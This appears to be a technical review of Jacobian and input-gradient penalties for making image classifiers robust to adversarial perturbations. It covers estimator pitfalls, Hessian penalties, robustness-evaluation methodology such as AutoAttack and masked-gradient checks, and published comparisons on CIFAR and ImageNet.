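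A gradient step on the 1→∞ norm changes more than the largest Jacobian entry, because entries share weights. In the running example, the first weight matrix has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and the second is diagonal with entries 1 and 3. The gradient is non-zero for three weights, including the zero weight from the first hidden unit to the second output. Lowering that weight below zero makes all four inputs affect the second output. The largest entry also differs between images in a batch, so the average gradient is less sparse than the gradient for any single image.

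If the selected row still changes too often, the developer can average uvᵀ over several rows with nearly the maximum length. A larger batch has a similar effect. The Frobenius penalty avoids the problem because the gradient of ½‖J‖_F² is J, but much of its effect may be on directions that an attacker would not choose.

### Errors from other parts of the network

Batch normalisation can mix the Jacobians of different images. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's logits depend on every other image in the batch. A single backward pass for the whole batch then adds these cross-effects to each image's gradient. Using a fixed mean and variance while computing the penalty removes them.

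Dropout, which switches off random units during training, causes a different error in the finite-difference version. If the passes for f(x) and f(x + εv) drop different units, the logits can differ even when v is zero. The developer can either drop the same units in both passes or turn dropout off when computing the penalty.

The power method can also divide by zero. If all the units in a layer are off at x, then Jv = 0 and the denominator in the formula for u is zero. The code should return a penalty of zero for that image, because an invalid number would spread to all the weights in the next update.

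### Curvature and Hessian penalties

Even an exact penalty at x can miss a steep slope nearby. For f(x) = 10x², the derivative at x = 0 is zero, but moving x by 0.2 changes the output by 0.4. The Hessian of an output, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the inputs, measures this curvature. If H is the Hessian of a smooth output f_i, then for an ℓ_2 perturbation δ of length at most ε,

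|f_i(x + δ) − f_i(x) − ∇f_i(x)ᵀδ| ≤ ½ε² max‖H‖_{2→2},

where the maximum is over the ball of radius ε. In the example, H = 20 and the bound is exactly 0.4.

A Hessian penalty adds an estimate of ‖H(x)‖_{2→2} to the loss. The product Hv is the gradient of ∇f_i(x)ᵀv with respect to x, so the power and Lanczos methods can estimate the norm without forming H. Training must also differentiate this product with respect to the weights, which takes more memory and computation than a Jacobian penalty. The penalty uses the Hessian only at the training points, so it can miss curvature elsewhere in the ball.

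For ReLU networks, the Hessian of a logit is zero wherever it exists, because all the curvature is at the points where units switch. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is not zero, but it equals

Jᵀ(diag(s) − ssᵀ)J.

In the running example this matrix is 0.249 · ddᵀ, with a spectral norm of about 1.75, where d = (−2, 1, 1, 1) is the margin's gradient. Penalising this norm reduces the margin's gradient at x but doesn't detect units that are about to switch.

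Comparing gradients at two points can detect changes that the gradient and Hessian at one point miss. The previous section's margin, g(x) = 0.3 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), has a zero gradient and a zero Hessian at (−0.1, 0), but after a step of (0.2, 0.2) its gradient is (−1, −1). A penalty on the difference between the two gradients would detect this change. However, the Jacobian at the starting point is zero and gives no direction for the step, so the developer must choose the step another way, such as by random sampling.

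## Testing the trained network, and what published comparisons found

A network can reduce its Jacobian penalty without becoming harder to attack, for instance by scaling down all its logits by the same factor, so a developer has to attack the trained network to find out whether the penalty helped. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack has searched a ball of fixed radius around each one for a misclassified input. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly without an attack.

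### Clean accuracy, attacks and test images

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a method can look better only because its developer accepted a larger drop. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, raised the weight of a gradient penalty on an ImageNet network from 1.2 to 1.4. Robust accuracy rose from 51.58% to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.78% to about 76.2%. A fair comparison requires tuning both methods to the same clean accuracy or reporting results for each at several regularisation strengths.

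Accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where that one failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested three public ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. The networks' accuracies were 40.0%, 59.3% and 61.3% under ten-step PGD, and 35.0%, 56.2% and 59.6% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, even PGD with 50 steps and five random restarts gave accuracies about seven points higher than AutoAttack did.

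AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. Some of its attacks use gradients to push an image towards particular wrong classes or to find the nearest decision boundary. Another, Square, queries the network without using gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A fixed set can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) cites earlier researchers who recommend designing attacks for the defence under test.

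The attacks should also cover norms that the training didn't target. The networks that Yan and colleagues trained against ℓ_∞ attacks looked robust, but an ℓ_1 attack reduced the accuracy of most of them to about 8%.

Robust accuracy measured on a small test set is noisy. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so two methods that differ by a point or two may be equally good. Testing both methods on the same images reduces the error in the measured difference.

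### Masked gradients

A defence masks gradients if gradient-based attacks fail on the network although adversarial perturbations exist nearby. This can happen when large logits make the loss gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation, or when the network has flat regions. In the earlier two-unit example, with margin g(x) = 0.3 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), a gradient attack that starts at (−0.1, 0) never moves, but the perturbation (0.25, 0.25) lowers the margin to −0.1. If the attack starts at a uniformly random point of the ℓ_∞ ball of radius 0.25 and follows the signs of the gradient, it finds an error about 46% of the time. The probability that ten random starts all fail is about 0.2%. Random starts are especially important for testing Jacobian penalties, because these penalties reward flatness at the data points.

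In an example from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images when attacking a normally trained ResNet-50. The ℓ_1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack then reduced the accuracy to zero, so PGD probably failed on those images because the gradients vanished, not because the network was robust.

Training on single-step attacks can produce the same failure on a large scale. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, this way. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under the single-step attack but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

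They checked their gradient-penalised Swin transformer for masking in several ways. The table lists the sign to look for and what they found.

| Check | Sign of masked gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Double AutoAttack's steps, except for Square | many more attacks succeed | success rate rose by 0.02 points |
| Add attacks with other losses | many more attacks succeed | success rate rose by 0.08 points |
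| Use perturbations computed on another network | they work better than the network's own gradients | accuracy 63.59%, against 54% with its own |
| Increase the radius | accuracy stays well above zero | accuracy fell smoothly towards zero |

None of these checks found masking.

### Jacobian norms relative to the margin

Jacobian norms can help explain a test result if the developer compares them with the margin. Finlay and Oberman give a condition that also accounts for curvature. Let m be the margin at x, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the linear approximation can underestimate the fall in the margin, for any input and any perturbation of size up to ε. No smaller perturbation than ε can change the prediction if

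m − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇m‖_{p*}.

A small gradient is therefore not enough if the margin is also small or if the gradient changes quickly nearby. For ordinary networks, ω has to be estimated from samples, so the condition is no longer a guarantee. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks tested, the estimate implied an error of at most 55.3% at radius 8/255, but attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

### Operator-norm penalties on CIFAR-10

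Roth and colleagues matched clean accuracy between methods more carefully than most. Their wide residual network, WRN-28-10, is larger than their seven-layer network.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 7 layers | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ_2 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ_∞ | 82.9% | – |
| ∞→2 norm of the Jacobian | 83.0% | – |
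| Spectral norms of the layers | 81.5% | – |

They plotted robust accuracy against the attack radius, using 2,000 test images for the smaller network and the whole test set for the larger one. On both networks, the curves for the spectral Jacobian penalty and ℓ_2 adversarial training were about equal, and far above the curve for normal training. The ∞→2 penalty likewise matched ℓ_∞ adversarial training under ℓ_∞ attacks. They also mixed adversarial training and the spectral penalty in varying proportions, and found that one could gradually replace the other.

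The penalty on the layers' spectral norms gave little robustness, although it lowered clean accuracy the most. Using ten power iterations per training step instead of one made no difference. Batch normalisation may partly explain why the penalty gave so little robustness. If a layer's weights shrink by a factor of ten, the normalisation that follows divides by a standard deviation that is also ten times smaller, so the output stays the same. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without making the network less sensitive.

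The singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian are consistent with these results. Adversarial training and the spectral Jacobian penalty made them much smaller, while the layer penalty left them almost unchanged. Smaller values alone wouldn't prove robustness, because they describe hidden activations rather than margins. Dividing the activations by ten and multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would shrink every singular value without changing any prediction. The attack results make it unlikely that such rescaling explains the smaller values here.

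Attack perturbations aligned most closely with the Jacobian's leading right singular vector and steadily less with each later one, except in an untrained random network. They aligned more closely with the leading vector under the two robust training methods than under normal training or the layer penalty, possibly because the robust networks are closer to linear, so the Jacobian at the image predicts the attack better.

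The weak point of this study is its attacks, which took ten PGD steps on the cross-entropy loss. Roth and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with more steps but report no gradient-free attack or transfer test, so the absolute accuracies are probably too high. The finding that the two methods have nearly equal accuracy is more trustworthy, although it would not hold if the penalty masked gradients and adversarial training didn't.

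The ℓ_2 radius of 1.75 also may not be directly comparable with the standard 0.5. It is three and a half times as large, which would normally reduce clean accuracy by more than the table shows. Preprocessing rescales each image to unit variance before it enters the network. If the radius applies after this step, then for an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, it corresponds to about 0.44 on the original scale, close to the standard radius.

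### Four norms on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

Tsyganov and colleagues compared squared penalties on four norms of the Jacobian, using WideResNet-16-10 and three training runs per method. On CIFAR-100, their own penalty raised PGD accuracy from 11.7% to 14.5%, and the Frobenius penalty raised it to 13.3%. They also ran the comparison on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

| Penalty | PGD accuracy |
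|---|---|
| None | 20.2 ± 0.1% |
| Frobenius | 20.7 ± 0.5% |
| Spectral | 20.0 ± 0.5% |
| "Infinity" | 19.7 ± 1.0% |
| "Two-to-infinity" | 23.4 ± 0.7% |

The attack took only two steps at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the standard ℓ_∞ radius for CIFAR-10. With so few steps, the ranking is uncertain, and a stronger attack might change it. On CIFAR-100, for example, the Frobenius penalty raised accuracy by 1.6 points under this attack but lowered it by 0.9 points under a single-step attack.

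The penalties' names are also misleading, because Tsyganov and colleagues store J with inputs as rows. Their "two-to-infinity" penalty is the 1→2 norm in this report's notation, and their "infinity" penalty is the 1→1 norm if it uses the same layout. Both are natural choices against an ℓ_1 attacker, but the single-step attack in their tests is an ℓ_∞ attack.

The ∞→2 norm can be far larger than the 1→2 norm. A TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 colour values. If only one of them affects the logits, the two norms are equal. If all of them affect the logits equally and in the same direction, the ∞→2 norm is 12,288 times as large. A match between the penalty's norm and the attack's norm therefore can't explain why this penalty did best against an ℓ_∞ attack. An ℓ_1 attack would have tested its purpose more directly.

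The penalty that performed best also used the most matrix-vector products. More products give a less noisy gradient, so part of its advantage may come from the estimator.

Tsyganov and colleagues also report the stable rank of the Jacobian, which on TinyImageNet fell from 30.9 without a penalty to between 27.8 and 28.8 with the Frobenius, spectral and "infinity" penalties. Stable rank describes how the sensitivity is spread over directions, not how large it is. Scaling the whole Jacobian doesn't change it, so a Jacobian with a stable rank of 1 can still have a very large norm.

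In a separate experiment on recommender systems, they penalised the 2→∞ norm of the matrix of predicted scores, which has one row per user and one column per item. The attack changed the learned vectors that represent users and items. On three datasets, the penalty preserved recommendation quality better than weight decay did once the attack was moderately strong. This is evidence for controlling the largest row norm of a matrix, but the experiment tested changes to the model's parameters rather than its inputs.

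### Input-gradient penalties before 2024

Jakubovitz and Giryes proposed Jacobian regularisation as a defence in 2018, a year before Hoffman and colleagues published their Frobenius penalty. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman described the evidence for input-gradient penalties as mixed and noted that no such penalty had yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

They tried to change this by penalising the squared norm of the loss gradient, using the norm dual to the attacker's and a finite difference instead of double backpropagation. Their attacks were more varied than those in the two studies of operator norms. They combined PGD with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-free attack and an attack designed to follow the decision boundary, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each of 1,000 images. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but one of the other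 attacks found a smaller one for a significant share. The table gives their ℓ_∞ results on CIFAR-10 as accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Training | Clean | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 h |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 h |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 h |
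| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 h |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 h |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five percentage points. At radius 8/255, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 leads by about that much, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points. The first comparison is more informative because the network trained at 2/255 also has higher clean accuracy than the network trained with the stronger penalty, as well as higher robust accuracy at both radii. The penalty gives lower accuracy but halves the training time.

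Anyone who reuses their λ should note that their "squared ℓ_1 norm" is the squared ℓ_1 norm divided by N, the number of inputs. Their ℓ_∞ attacker steps in the direction sign(∇ℓ)/√N, so the loss changes by ‖∇ℓ‖_1/√N per unit step, and squaring this gives the factor of 1/N.

Under ℓ_2 attacks, the network trained with the strongest penalty did best, with an average distance to the nearest adversarial image of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the better adversarially trained network. But that network was trained against ℓ_∞ attacks and its clean accuracy was four points higher, so the result doesn't show that the penalty works better than ℓ_2 adversarial training.

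On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman increased the average ℓ_2 distance from 0.55 to 1.75, while top-5 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. Training took about two thirds longer than normal. They did not compare this network with an adversarially trained one because multi-step training on ImageNet would have taken too long.

### ImageNet with smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made that comparison on Swin-B, the base-size Swin transformer. They penalised the ℓ_1 norm of the loss gradient on unperturbed images, which matches an ℓ_∞ attacker, using ordinary double backpropagation. The adversarial training used three PGD steps at radius 4/255. Both robust networks started from the same kind of pre-trained model, and their clean accuracies differ by only 0.6 points.

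| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

At the largest of these radii, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the training time. At the two smaller radii, the gap was about one percentage point or less, although adversarial training might have done better there with a smaller training radius. Under PGD attacks of up to 32/255, the gap grew but stayed below ten points.

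The best model in their survey of public networks was a larger Swin transformer that Liu and colleagues had trained adversarially. It correctly classified 78.53% of clean images, and 59.56% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 4/255, or four steps on the 0–255 scale. This was the state of the art for this ImageNet test at the time of the survey in 2024, and newer models may have passed it.

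#### Equal gradients, unequal robustness

At the unperturbed images, the loss gradients of the two robust Swin-B networks had the same average ℓ_2 norm, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after normal training. The average spectral norms of their loss Hessians were also close, 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. These measurements alone would not have revealed the 4.5-point difference in robust accuracy between the two networks.

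As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image towards its attacked version, the gradient norm increased in both networks, but faster in the one trained with the penalty. That network also deviated from linearity more than twice as much, on average, under random perturbations within the ball. They suggest that the penalty overfits to the unperturbed images.

Penalising the gradient elsewhere in the ball had mixed effects. Ten further epochs with the penalty on images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Training the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty at attacked images gave a robust accuracy of 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training alone, but clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Most of that network's robustness came from its earlier adversarial training.

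The direction of the gradient also seems to matter. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align the gradients of its logits with the edges in each image, using cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' length. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. This is more than half the robustness of adversarial training, even though the loss term places no limit on the gradient norm. The training may still have reduced the norm indirectly.

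#### The effect of the activation function

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier gradient penalties had done worse, so they replaced the ReLUs of a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which are both smooth. They fine-tuned each version briefly and then trained it with the penalty or with adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

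| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

With ReLUs, the penalty severely reduced even clean accuracy. Smooth activations raised the robust accuracy of networks trained with the penalty by more than 23 points, but that of adversarially trained networks by less than two. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable where units switch on or off, so a step that should reduce the penalty may fail to do so.

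Jacobian penalties don't always fail on ReLU networks. Roth and colleagues obtained strong results with ReLUs, but their finite difference spans the whole attack radius and so includes the effect of units that switch along the way. Finlay and Oberman also used ReLUs and finite differences, but their step moved each CIFAR-10 colour value by only about 0.05 on the 0–255 scale, far too little to reveal most of the switching within the attack radius. Their networks may have avoided the collapse because the penalties were milder and reduced clean accuracy less. None of these studies compares short and long steps on the same ReLU network at the same penalty strength.

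Successful training also depends on the optimiser. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that with penalties strong enough to rival adversarial training, training collapsed, even with smooth activations, unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and began with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training, and a fixed step size does not adapt to this change.

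#### A smaller test on CIFAR-10

The same penalty also worked on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network than Swin-B. The network trained with the penalty had an accuracy of 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 77.74% on clean images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. Because the clean accuracies differ so much, these results don't show which method is more robust at equal clean accuracy. A stronger penalty might have closed the robustness gap while keeping some of the advantage on clean images.

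### Why the studies disagree about the best norm

Roth and colleagues expected the spectral penalty to beat the Frobenius penalty, because the leading singular direction determines the worst ℓ_2 perturbation, but they didn't test the Frobenius penalty. Tsyganov and colleagues compared the two penalties and found no clear difference on TinyImageNet, where neither did much better than training without a penalty.

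The strength of the penalties probably explains much of the contrast. The spectral penalty of Roth and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 points on the seven-layer network, and the gradient penalty lowered it by 6.4 points on Swin-B. With the Frobenius and spectral penalties of Tsyganov and colleagues, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 75.5% to 75.7%. Penalties this mild may improve generalisation without changing the network enough to resist attacks. The results of Tsyganov and colleagues therefore don't contradict the finding that a strong spectral penalty can match adversarial training.

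The spectrum of the Jacobian may also reduce the advantage of the spectral norm. Its stable rank is about 30, so many directions must be fairly sensitive. A Frobenius penalty reduces the sensitivity of all of them at once, while a spectral penalty reduces only the largest singular value until another becomes the largest. If one singular value dominated, the two penalties would have nearly the same gradient, and the choice would matter little. The spectral norm should have its clearest advantage between these extremes, when a few directions are much more sensitive than the rest.

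The Swin-B result shows that Roth and colleagues' objection to penalising a single loss gradient is too strong for networks with smooth activations. The remaining gap of 4.5 points seems to come from changes in the gradient away from the image, which a more accurate estimate of the Jacobian's norm at the image would not detect.
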